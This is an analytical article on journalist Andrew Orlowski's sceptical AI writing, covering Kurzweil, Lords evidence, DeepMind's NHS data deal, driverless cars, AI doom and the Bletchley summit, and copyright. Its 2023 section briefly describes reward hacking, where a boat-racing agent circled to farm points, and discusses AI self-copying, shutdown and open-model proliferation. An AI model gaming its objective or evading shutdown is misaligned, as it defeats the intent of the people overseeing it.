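# Andrew Orlowski's sceptical writing on artificial intelligence

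## From The Register to the Telegraph: Orlowski's early writing on AI, to 2022

Andrew Orlowski is a British journalist who has written about the technology industry since the 1990s, mostly as a critic. He became known at The Register, a technology news site, and now writes a weekly column for the Daily Telegraph. He argues that artificial intelligence can do far less than its promoters and alarmists say, and that the fear of human extinction by AI is a belief held by elites. He also argues that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, music, video or code, usually after training on human work of the same kind) takes other people's work and returns little. His doubts about what AI can do came first, years before most people had used a capable chatbot.

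A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write and code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks; older writers often called much the same idea "strong AI". The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The public had no capable LLM to try for nearly all of Orlowski's time at The Register, so arguments about AI were usually about robots, cars, jobs or the distant future.

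In *About Andrew*, a page on his website, Orlowski (2025) writes that he was a software engineer before he became a journalist, and that he helped The Register grow from four staff to more than forty. He covered the industry from San Francisco for seven years, until 2006, first as West Coast bureau chief and then as US editor. The encyclopedia article *Andrew Orlowski* states that he worked at the site for 19 years. He left as executive editor in May 2019, started writing for the Telegraph that September, and became a regular business columnist there in March 2021.

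Orlowski built his reputation on early criticism of Silicon Valley. In 2003 he coined the word "googlewashing" to describe what had happened to the phrase "second superpower". The New York Times had applied the phrase to world public opinion during the protests against war. Within weeks a prominent blogger used it for something else, and so many sites linked to the blogger's piece that the original meaning almost vanished from Google's first pages of results. Orlowski argued that a search engine could bury an idea without anyone deciding to do so. He went on to attack Wikipedia and the politicians who courted Google. He also called the web "a secular religion", and later made a similar charge against believers in AI. He worked on *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, Adam Curtis's 2011 BBC series about techno-utopianism. By the time he wrote about AI, he already distrusted the people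 selling it, and much of his writing on the subject is about them rather than the software.

### Kurzweil's Singularity

That habit shows in what he said about Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* dates the Singularity to about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the hardware calculation behind that date. Kurzweil estimates that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would by then be spending at least $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year would add about 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at the same figure. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and a year's spending would buy a billion times the capacity of humanity. He places the Singularity at that point and, as Williams reports in *The Singularity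 Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, defines it as a period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed".

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, finds gaps in this argument. It is unclear why machines would transform life in the 2040s, when they are a billion times more powerful than all human brains, but not in the early 2030s, when they already equal them. Software also has to keep up with hardware. Kurzweil argues that it will because understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, which other writers dispute.

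Orlowski instead questioned the motives of people who want the Singularity. He said it was not a vision for society of the sort that Lenin or Milton Friedman had: "It is rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship." The remark is memorable, but it has no bearing on whether the machines will arrive, and a reader could accept it and still think Kurzweil's date is about right.

### The "fake news" column

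He addressed the technology itself in January 2017. In *‘Artificial Intelligence’ was 2016’s fake news*, Orlowski (2017) wrote, "Almost everything you read about AI is fake news." He argued that Silicon Valley had worn out "the internet" as a vehicle for its fantasies and for bullying other industries, and had replaced it with "AI". Reporters went along, he said, by willing themselves into the mind of a three-year-old so that they would be impressed.

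In the column, Orlowski acknowledged that the technology had made progress. Neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells, which learn from examples) could process more data than before, and faster. Speech recognition had been improving quietly for three decades. But he considered these gains specialised and of limited use, and compared them to the "internet of things", where dull progress goes on for years without changing much. He objected to coverage that exaggerated such progress.

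Orlowski put his case as a quiz. He asked whether AI had replaced 3 million, 300,000 or no human jobs in 2016, and suspected that few pundits would choose the right answer, which was "of course" none. He also asked which recent theoretical or technical breakthrough explained the surge in AI coverage, and answered that there hadn't been one.

Orlowski himself contradicted his answer about breakthroughs later that year. In October 2017 he told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that machine learning was "the one big breakthrough we have seen", and described it as an innovation of the previous five years, according to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. His timing was also unlucky, because in June 2017, five months after the column, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design on which today's LLMs run.

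The answer about jobs was better. Sarah O'Connor, employment correspondent of the Financial Times, told the same committee about a law firm that had built an AI to do due diligence on mergers, work that would otherwise take 20 junior lawyers two nights of reading. She did not say that anyone had lost a job because of it. Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC added that studies looking back over 20 years had found certain tasks wiped out, but not entire professions. If "replace" means a whole job disappears, "none" was probably too low for 2016, but closer to the truth than 300,000.

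The easy answer to Orlowski's multiple-choice question is plainly wrong in 2026, but there is no agreed answer to replace it. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing more than half a million rides a week. A person would have earned money driving many of those passengers, even if some of them would otherwise have walked or taken the bus. A total across the economy is much harder to give, because layoff counts miss the jobs lost when firms use software instead of hiring, and any new work that AI creates has to be set against the losses.

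### Evidence to the House of Lords

At the Lords hearing on 10 October 2017, Orlowski argued more carefully than he had in the column. He began with a paradox the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out some 30 years earlier, that a computer can fairly easily play games at an adult level but can match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old only with extreme difficulty. Orlowski said that machine learning works best with clean data, while a robot has to cope with the dirty data of the real world. Huge productivity gains would need robots that could cope, and he argued that machine learning was not producing them. He expected robotics to keep improving steadily, with no giant step, and therefore thought that expectations of AI far exceeded anything likely in "five or 10 years, at the very least".

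On this view, games were a distraction. When Cellan-Jones praised Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the London company whose AlphaGo program had beaten champions at the board game Go, Orlowski agreed that Hassabis was "a phenomenal showman" but said the subject needed more than showmanship.

Orlowski's argument is weakest where it moves from productivity to robots. Much paid work consists of reading, writing, calculating and coding, and Moravec's paradox, taken literally, implies that such work is easy for machines. Orlowski could have used the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion about lawyers and programmers. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which needs no robotic body, just over five years after the hearing.

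He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, who had said a month earlier that the field should discard its methods and start again. Hinton was criticising backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal connections after each error. Researchers kept using it, and later trained the LLMs of the 2020s with it.

Orlowski's criticism of the employment forecasts was stronger. The most quoted forecast was an Oxford study that estimated 47% of jobs were at risk. He compared the literature to "check kiting", a fraud in which someone keeps writing cheques between accounts that don't hold the money. He said the study's primary source was a 2011 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who then cited the study in a newer book. Others in the room also questioned the 47% figure. Cellan-Jones said that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had reduced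 it to 7% or 8%, and Lord Giddens pointed out that it had never been a prediction of how many people would lose their jobs. Orlowski's theory, which he took up from O'Connor, was that the story spread anyway because this time the threat was to the middle classes.

Orlowski reminded the committee that Japan had spent heavily on AI in the 1980s and, in his judgement, wasted the money. He wanted "red teams", meaning a professional naysayer inside each project whose job is to find everything wrong with it. He also wanted funders to back strange ideas for years without looking for a quick return, which suggests he did not think the whole field was worthless.

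*About Andrew* describes him as the "only sceptical voice" to give oral evidence to the inquiry, but the transcript contradicts this. Viscount Ridley spoke of "the extreme scepticism of you three", though he admitted he was exaggerating. O'Connor said that AI was overhyped, and Cellan-Jones was "pretty sceptical" of a driverless-car revolution. Orlowski went furthest. Cellan-Jones said that he echoed Orlowski, "although perhaps not in so extreme a way". Ridley wondered whether the journalists would turn out to be right in 10 years and the scientists in 20. The web page also says that Orlowski predicted in 2022 that generative AI would never fulfil its promises but would impose enormous social and economic costs on everyone else.

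### DeepMind and the Royal Free

The peers also asked about personal data, three months after a ruling on the most prominent British case of an AI company using it. In July 2015 DeepMind, which Google had bought, began working with the Royal Free hospital trust in London on an app, later named Streams, to tell doctors when a patient was at risk of acute kidney injury. The trust signed an agreement with Google UK on 30 September 2015. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial patient records, including information that identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years.

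The patients did not know about the arrangement, which New Scientist raised questions about in April 2016. Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed 'Inappropriate'* (2017) reported that Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the Department of Health on patient privacy, wrote to the trust's medical director in February 2017 that the legal basis for the transfer was inappropriate.

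The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in the UK, ruled against the hospital on 3 July 2017. *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2017) records that the trust "failed to comply with the Data Protection Act" when it gave patient details to DeepMind. The trust had to sign an undertaking to change its practices. Kwon, in *Google’s DeepMind, UK’s NHS Criticized for Sharing Data*, wrote that two reports on the affair had found only the health service in breach of the law. This is because data protection law places most of the legal duty on the "controller", which decides what happens to personal data, and less on the "processor", which handles the data on the controller's instructions. DeepMind (2017) stressed that it had only ever been the processor, but admitted that in its hurry to achieve something it had "underestimated the complexity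 of the NHS and of the rules around patient data".

None of this makes the deal look much better to a patient. The Information Commissioner's Office later wrote, in *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*, that the trust had shared vast amounts of sensitive information without people's knowledge or consent and had given them no chance to opt out.

One patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information, a wrong under common law. Simmons & Simmons' *Google and DeepMind face claim for unauthorised NHS medical record use* (2022) described his argument in August of that year. The High Court threw out the claim in May 2023 because he could not show that every member of such a large and varied group had a viable claim, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

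Orlowski argued from principle when he spoke to the Lords in 2017, and did not mention the Royal Free by name. He said that individuals are sovereign over their data and may make contracts about it with companies or with the state: "If we go in any other direction, I see disaster." He offered software licensing as a model. Some licences, he said, let a teenager in a bedroom play with the code for free but require anyone who exploits it commercially to pay a royalty, and nobody had tried that with data. Ridley said it sounded like landowners in the 1920s demanding a fee from aeroplanes overhead. Orlowski replied that he did not want to force the plane off its route, only to let people refuse a particular use, such as an insurer seeing their records.

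By 2024 Orlowski had shortened the story to DeepMind "scraping millions of NHS health records", a phrase he used in an attack on Mustafa Suleyman, one of the company's founders. "Millions" is a stretch for 1.6 million, but "scraping" is more misleading. It normally means using software to copy material from websites, usually without asking, whereas a public hospital gave DeepMind these records under a signed agreement. The phrase does convey what mattered to patients, that nobody had asked them. But it puts all the blame on the technology company, when the regulator held the hospital legally responsible.

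### Driverless cars

Orlowski made his clearest forecast about driverless cars, and it is also the one that events have tested most clearly. He told the Lords that he was not aware of "one self-driving truck that can park". He said that a lorry that could follow a clear road in good weather was only semi-autonomous and did no more than cars already on the market.

Three months later his site interviewed the transport writer Christian Wolmar about what Wolmar calls the Holborn Problem, after a crowded district of central London. The Register's *Brit transport pundit Christian Wolmar on why the driverless car is on...* (2018) explains that a driverless car must stop whenever a pedestrian steps into the road if it is to count as safe. When a human driver edges forward at a busy crossing, people give way because they can't be sure the driver will stop. If they know a car will always stop, they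 keep crossing, and the car can't move until the crowd has gone. One solution is to fence pedestrians off from the road. Orlowski took the demand for such fencing as a sign that the technology's backers put cars before people.

In his Telegraph column of August 2021, Orlowski declared the dream of driverless cars "all but dead". According to Highways News' *Mainstream journalist warns the Driverless dream "on the road to disaster"*, he was responding to an American investigation into Teslas that had crashed into ambulances and fire engines with their lights flashing. He wrote that the question for the driverless car's obituary was "not why it failed, but why people ever thought it would succeed". But the Teslas had drivers, whom the company told to keep watching the road. They were semi-autonomous by the distinction Orlowski had drawn for the Lords, and their crashes were poor evidence about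 cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had by then been carrying the public in such cars around the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, for ten months.

A year later Orlowski turned from the engineering to the market, arguing in *Self-driving cars are going nowhere*, his own summary of the August 2022 column, that there was no evidence consumers had ever wanted such cars. He wrote that the demand came from people who talk about technology for a living, mostly public officials and "future-gazers", and that cheap money had kept the effort going.

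For a while this looked shrewd. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint venture, that October, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024. He could fairly claim to have been right if he had written that most of the companies would fail.

But Orlowski dismissed the self-driving car itself, and Waymo's half a million rides a week show that he was wrong. He was also wrong about consumers, at least for taxis, since passengers choose the rides. The Holborn Problem remains, because a crowd can still hold up a car that always gives way, but a taxi firm can lose some minutes to crowds and stay in business. Waymo already operates on ordinary city streets that pedestrians still use.

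The best safety figures come from Waymo itself. Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, and much depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Still, the comparison would have to be badly wrong for human drivers to have had fewer injury crashes.

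The remaining trouble is of a kind Orlowski would recognise from his argument about the world's dirty data. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one of them had no fix yet.

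## The case against AI doom and the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

After years of telling readers that AI would not arrive on schedule, Orlowski turned his attention in 2023 to people who feared it would arrive too soon. That year the British government went from saying little about the dangers of advanced AI to hosting the first international summit on them, at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking centre. He was most annoyed by fears of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many of the people who had done most to spread these fears belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its donors fund work on AI risk.

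In March, Orlowski wrote that the technology could not do what people feared. In December, he wrote that people believed in the danger because the belief brought them status, money or a break from harder problems. The December argument depends heavily on the March one, because the belief has to be shown to be false before anyone needs to explain why people hold a false belief.

### The unstoppable algorithm

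Remarks by Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP on the Commons Science and Technology Committee, prompted Orlowski to write *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is* for the online magazine spiked. The article describes a hearing in early 2023 at which Fletcher asked witnesses from Google, Microsoft and BT about "long-term planning algorithms that are going to be smarter than us". She worried that such an algorithm, once "set a mission", might decide to remove all cows, or all humans, from the planet, and that stopping it might mean unplugging every server in the world. Microsoft's witness replied that he didn't know what a long-term planning algorithm was.

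Orlowski answered that no AI model in use did any long-term planning, "nor would they be even remotely capable of it". ChatGPT could summarise, translate and predict text with moderate success, but nobody had to act on what it produced: "The machine follows our instructions, not the other way around." He also argued that a model could not copy itself from server to server as malware does, because malware is tiny and easy to camouflage, while a model is huge. Anyone running a server would notice an unauthorised model and could switch it off.

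Most of this was a fair description of ChatGPT in March 2023, which waited for a question, answered it and stopped. For support Orlowski cited two Oxford researchers who had given evidence to the same committee. Michael Osborne had said that the best programs failed at problems a child could solve, and Michael Cohen could think of no case where AI had replaced people rather than helped them. They were odd choices, because Osborne had co-written the jobs forecast that Orlowski had compared to cheque fraud in front of the Lords, and both men had also warned the MPs about existential risk. Cohen had told them that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Neither man saw a contradiction between weak programs now and dangerous ones later, and Fletcher's question, which began "We are about to use technology to create", was about the future.

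Orlowski's claim about planning has aged worst. In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern machine learning, co-wrote a letter warning that AI systems could soon plan, pursue goals and "act in the world", as James Phillips, a former Downing Street adviser, noted in The Spectator Australia's *Mind games* (2023). By 2026 companies were running LLMs as agents, which break a goal into steps, use other software and work for hours unsupervised. Orlowski had ruled out any such planning, though these agents are still a long way from planning the future of humanity.

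His line about instructions was already doubtful when he wrote it. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns credit for a task without properly doing it.

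A machine can do all this without a will of its own. An agent that games its score follows its instructions to the letter, but it pursues the goal people gave it by means they did not want. The same thing goes wrong in Fletcher's story about the cows. She also said the technology would have "an interest in surviving", but the boat going round in circles is not evidence of that.

Orlowski's points about copying and the off switch were stronger. The largest models still need racks of specialised chips, and they don't spread like viruses. But his argument assumes that whoever runs the server wants to turn the model off. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, who helped to organise it, told MPs that opponents of open-source AI call it "irreversible proliferation", because a company that publishes a full model cannot take it back (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*,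 2023). People can then copy the model, and no single operator can switch off every copy. Phillips wanted the government to enforce "kill switches" around advanced models. So he agreed with Orlowski that people can turn a machine off, but thought somebody had to make sure of it in advance.

### "QAnon for posh people"

By December Orlowski had turned from AI itself to the people who feared it. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), again for spiked, he called speculation about killer AI "a bit like QAnon for posh people". QAnon is the American conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump secretly fights a ring of powerful child abusers, and its followers build up the story together online. Orlowski thought policy people were doing the same with AI, each trying to imagine a wilder doomsday than the last, except that for them it was "a marker of very high status". A Whitehall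 insider told him that anyone who questioned the story would have no career there. Politicians, in his view, joined in because they could not fill potholes or shorten NHS waiting lists but could claim to have saved the world from a computer.

Orlowski also retold the Fletcher story in a more exaggerated form. He now described her computer as "sentient and invincible", and mocked the idea of a machine that could replicate itself but not survive being unplugged. In his March version, she had said that one would have to unplug every server on the globe, which is a different problem from unplugging one machine.

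Ministers changed their tone on existential risk between 2021 and 2023. Orlowski wrote that the National AI Strategy of September 2021 gave the subject three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, having "sensibly concluded" that AI wasn't very likely to harm us. The strategy was brief on the subject, but it said that the government took the long-term risk from AGI seriously. Two years later Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that the coming summit would address the danger of "losing control of the machines", as LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) reported.

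Orlowski attributed the change to "tech-bro advisers", chiefly Clifford, an investor who chaired the government's new research agency and advised Rishi Sunak, the prime minister. He wrote that Clifford had warned in June that we have "two years to save the world" from AI. The quotation marks are a problem because Clifford's remarks to TalkTV, printed at length in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), were more guarded. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he replied, "I think it is not zero." He said that, given where he expected models to be in two years, AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks could "kill many humans – not all humans". He placed the idea that computers would surpass human intelligence in that time at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

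Clifford came closest to giving a deadline when he said, as quoted in The National (2023), that unless people started to think about regulation and safety now, in two years there would be "systems that are very powerful indeed". He later said that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, the engineers' professional body. The coverage was careless in both directions, and Verdict, a technology site, misreported his "not zero" chance of extinction as "zero". Orlowski had quoted the alarm in the press and attributed it to Clifford.

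Orlowski also left out Sunak's hedges, though he did not invent the alarm. The prime minister did compare AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but YouGov quoted him as saying "there is a case to believe" it may pose such a risk. In his main speech before the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He also raised the prospect of humanity "losing control of AI completely", which led Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, to suggest "Dr Doom" as a nickname.

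His account also leaves out the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, an obvious reason for a government to think again between 2021 and 2023. What Clifford told the MPs could worry someone who had never met an effective altruist. He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that companies would spend 10 to 100 times as much on models due in 2024, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

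### Wrong 59 per cent of the time?

Orlowski answered people impressed by GPT-4 by citing Stanford research. He wrote that the research showed that in real clinical situations the model was "wrong 59 per cent of the time" and gave "potentially lethal advice seven per cent of the time".

Orlowski's figures come from Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023). Researchers took 64 questions that doctors had once sent to a consultation service and asked twelve clinicians to compare GPT-4's answers with the service's. The answers agreed 41% of the time, and Orlowski evidently counted the other 59% as wrong. But in 29% of cases the clinicians could not tell whether the answers agreed, which leaves about 30% where they disagreed. The 7% were answers with errors that might harm a patient, mostly because GPT-4 had made up citations, and the study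 did not assess whether the advice was lethal.

A fuller paper had been out for eight months when Orlowski wrote. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs*, Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as harmful only if more than six of the twelve physicians thought so, and none of the 66 answers met that threshold. By the same rule, 13 answers matched the service's, 15 did not, and the physicians could not assess 3. They reached no majority on the other 35. Orlowski could fairly have reported that fewer than one in five answers clearly matched, with the caveat that the service had drawn its answers from Stanford's patient records, which GPT-4 could not see.

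Later models score far higher, though on different tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a Nature Medicine study in which GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare scenarios and Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

### The believers and their money

Orlowski called the people behind the alarm "weirdos" and borrowed a name for their beliefs, TESCREAL, from the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

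- transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a Singularity such as Kurzweil's
- cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to clearer reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now

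Gebru is best known for work on the harm AI already does, such as bias against women and black people, and she and Torres regard the pursuit of AGI as a distraction from that harm. Orlowski used their label but did not share their politics. In June he had mocked the "burgeoning AI ethics community" in UnHerd (2023) for fretting over "bias, diversity and representation issues".

The label also groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want to stop it. Orlowski saw this, and replied that both camps share an "eschatological certainty" that a god-like AGI is coming. Some of them do, but Clifford's "not zero" is hardly certainty. It is also possible to reject the creed and keep some of the worry. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2025), for example, finds gaps and weaknesses in both longtermism and effective altruism, but it takes long-term risks from AI seriously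 and objects only to making AGI the sole focus.

Orlowski's figure of "some $500million" in funding came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who tracks the groups that warn of AI doom. It is plausible, since Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, put roughly $400 million of its first $3 billion in grants into AI. Fortune (2025) reported her later total as more than $1 billion, from a small circle that included Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. By then David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was using her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured.

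Her totals cover efforts to study the risk as well as efforts to persuade governments, so they do not measure lobbying alone, let alone lobbying in Whitehall. The sum is also not large for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. It wants other donors to give more to AI safety, so it has a reason to make the sum look small.

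Some who shared Orlowski's suspicion were on the left. Tiratelli (2023) had made much the same charge in April in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*, written for Novara Media. In October, Byline Times (2023) asked who was on the government's AI taskforce and whether public money was going to private benefit.

Some of Weiss-Blatt's own evidence is awkward for the argument about status. Orlowski wrote that effective altruism had become obsessed with AI "in recent years". In her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that the obsession was there from the beginning and that the movement's leaders hid it by promoting malaria nets in public. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who warned in 2015 that putting AI in the movement's public face was "just shooting yourself in the foot". If that is right, the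 leaders held the belief for years while it was bad for their reputation. Fashion may well explain why people adopted the belief in 2023, but it can't explain why the early believers held it.

### Does it matter who pays?

Orlowski's evidence about funding is a reason to give less weight to the number of people repeating a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If one foundation paid for fifty reports warning of extinction, those reports are much weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions. The funding has no bearing on people the donors did not pay, or on arguments that a reader can check.

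The obvious test of Orlowski's case is a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had just left Google, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Orlowski had relied on Hinton's authority in 2017, when Hinton was criticising his own field, but did not mention him in December 2023. The company bosses are less persuasive than Hinton, because warning that their product might end the world also promotes it as powerful.

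The long list of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the organisers kept the text short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived, and that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". The statement shows that the worry had spread well beyond effective altruists, but it gives no reason to think extinction is likely.

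Phillips gives another account of how the worry reached government. He had worked in No. 10 as one of the "weirdos and misfits" recruited by Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser. His team often spoke to AI researchers, and he wrote that those at technology companies believed they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public, and that some were frightened of what they were making. Like the remark from Orlowski's Whitehall insider, this is hearsay from unnamed people. If Phillips is right, some of the alarm came from the researchers themselves and would have reached Downing Street without any donor's help.

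### Capture and the summit

When Orlowski wrote that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", he meant that officials and ministers had adopted a creed. Regulatory capture normally means that interests shape the rules meant to restrain them. He came closest to alleging this in the UnHerd piece, where he complained of "self-interested or poorly-equipped 'experts'" and of wolves agreeing to regulate the sheep, but he did not say how the wolves would profit from the rules. The only favour to AI companies he described was a proposal to weaken copyright, which would remove a restraint on them.

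Phillips, whom Orlowski would presumably count among the captured, was much more worried about the firms. He wrote that they disliked proper outside regulation and might end up "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase when he closed the summit, to argue that the state should test AI models itself.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme dangers before release, although Clifford admitted to the MPs that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". Britain set up a permanent AI Safety Institute, with £100 million for that financial year and the next, and Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science.

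In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill judged this to be close to the best result anyone could have expected. Gill wrote that television coverage had focused mostly on driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, and doubted that voters would remember any of it. If ministers had wanted fears of doomsday to distract the public from everyday problems such as potholes, the coverage did not help them. Some of the summit also dealt with quite ordinary matters, such as a demonstration, described by Clifford, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when there were hints that the person asking was working class.

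Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, shared many of Orlowski's doubts but made the defence of the summit that Orlowski would have found hardest to dismiss. He attended the first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin thought the existential threat "probably remote". He recalled that governments had once warned, in good faith, of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while neglecting the software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. "Hype hurts security," he wrote. This is a better argument than the one about potholes because it identifies what the alarm displaces. Yet Martin still called the summit "a very good idea", since governments had held no such conversation before the internet spread and had suffered the consequences. He also reported that Meta had come in force to argue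 the optimists' case, so sceptics were not shut out of the summit, whether or not scepticism harmed a junior official's career.

If believers in AI doom did capture Westminster in 2023, their influence did not last long. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, quoted Sunak, by then out of office, as saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". Clifford later wrote an AI plan for the Labour government that was mostly about growth. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, described a Westminster captured by enthusiasm for AI, where an act of parliament already contained text written by an LLM.

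## Copyright, creative work and Labour's AI plan, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 Orlowski took up the complaint that AI companies had copied the work of writers, musicians and artists without asking, and were selling products that competed with it. Unlike his arguments about driverless cars and killer AI, this one did not depend on how capable the machines would become.

### "Freeware"

In his July 2024 Daily Telegraph column *Microsoft's obsession with artificial intelligence could be its downfall*, Orlowski criticised Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft. An interviewer had asked Suleyman whether AI companies had in effect stolen the world's intellectual property. Suleyman replied that under a "social contract" going back to the 1990s, anyone could copy what was on the open web, and said "that has been freeware, if you like." Orlowski compared this to an email he once had from a primary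 school pupil in Kentucky, who defended music piracy with the words "Its not stealing its in the air."

Orlowski wrote that fair use is a peculiarity of American law that applies only in quite narrow circumstances and means nothing in most other countries. It is an "affirmative defence", so a company that relies on it has to justify its copying in court. On the social contract, he wrote that judges interpret existing law and are rarely impressed by defendants who bring "imaginary laws". He also quoted Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI developer, who said that AI companies pay billions for talent and computing power but expect to get the third thing they need, training data, for free.

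Orlowski did not mention that Suleyman put websites that expressly forbid scraping in a separate category, which he called a grey area for the courts. But Suleyman's general claim was still wrong, because people who publish something on the web do not give up their copyright in it, and even real freeware usually comes with a licence.

The word "narrow" is harder to defend. In deciding whether copying is fair use, American judges weigh its purpose, including whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much the defendant took; and the effect on the original's market. The doctrine has no closed list of permitted uses, so it can cover many kinds of copying. In 2015 an appeal court let Google scan millions of books to build a search tool. The British equivalent, "fair dealing", covers only listed purposes such as criticism and news reporting.

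Two federal judges in California applied these tests to generative AI in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training an LLM on books was fair use because the output was so different from the books. He ruled separately that the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a central library were not fair use. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, but the settlement was over piracy, and Anthropic had won on training.

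In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains, both decisions depended on the facts presented in each case.

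Neither company's win depended on the material it copied being available on the web, so Orlowski was right about the social contract. But he gave readers little reason to expect that fair use would cover commercial copying on this scale, as it did in both cases.

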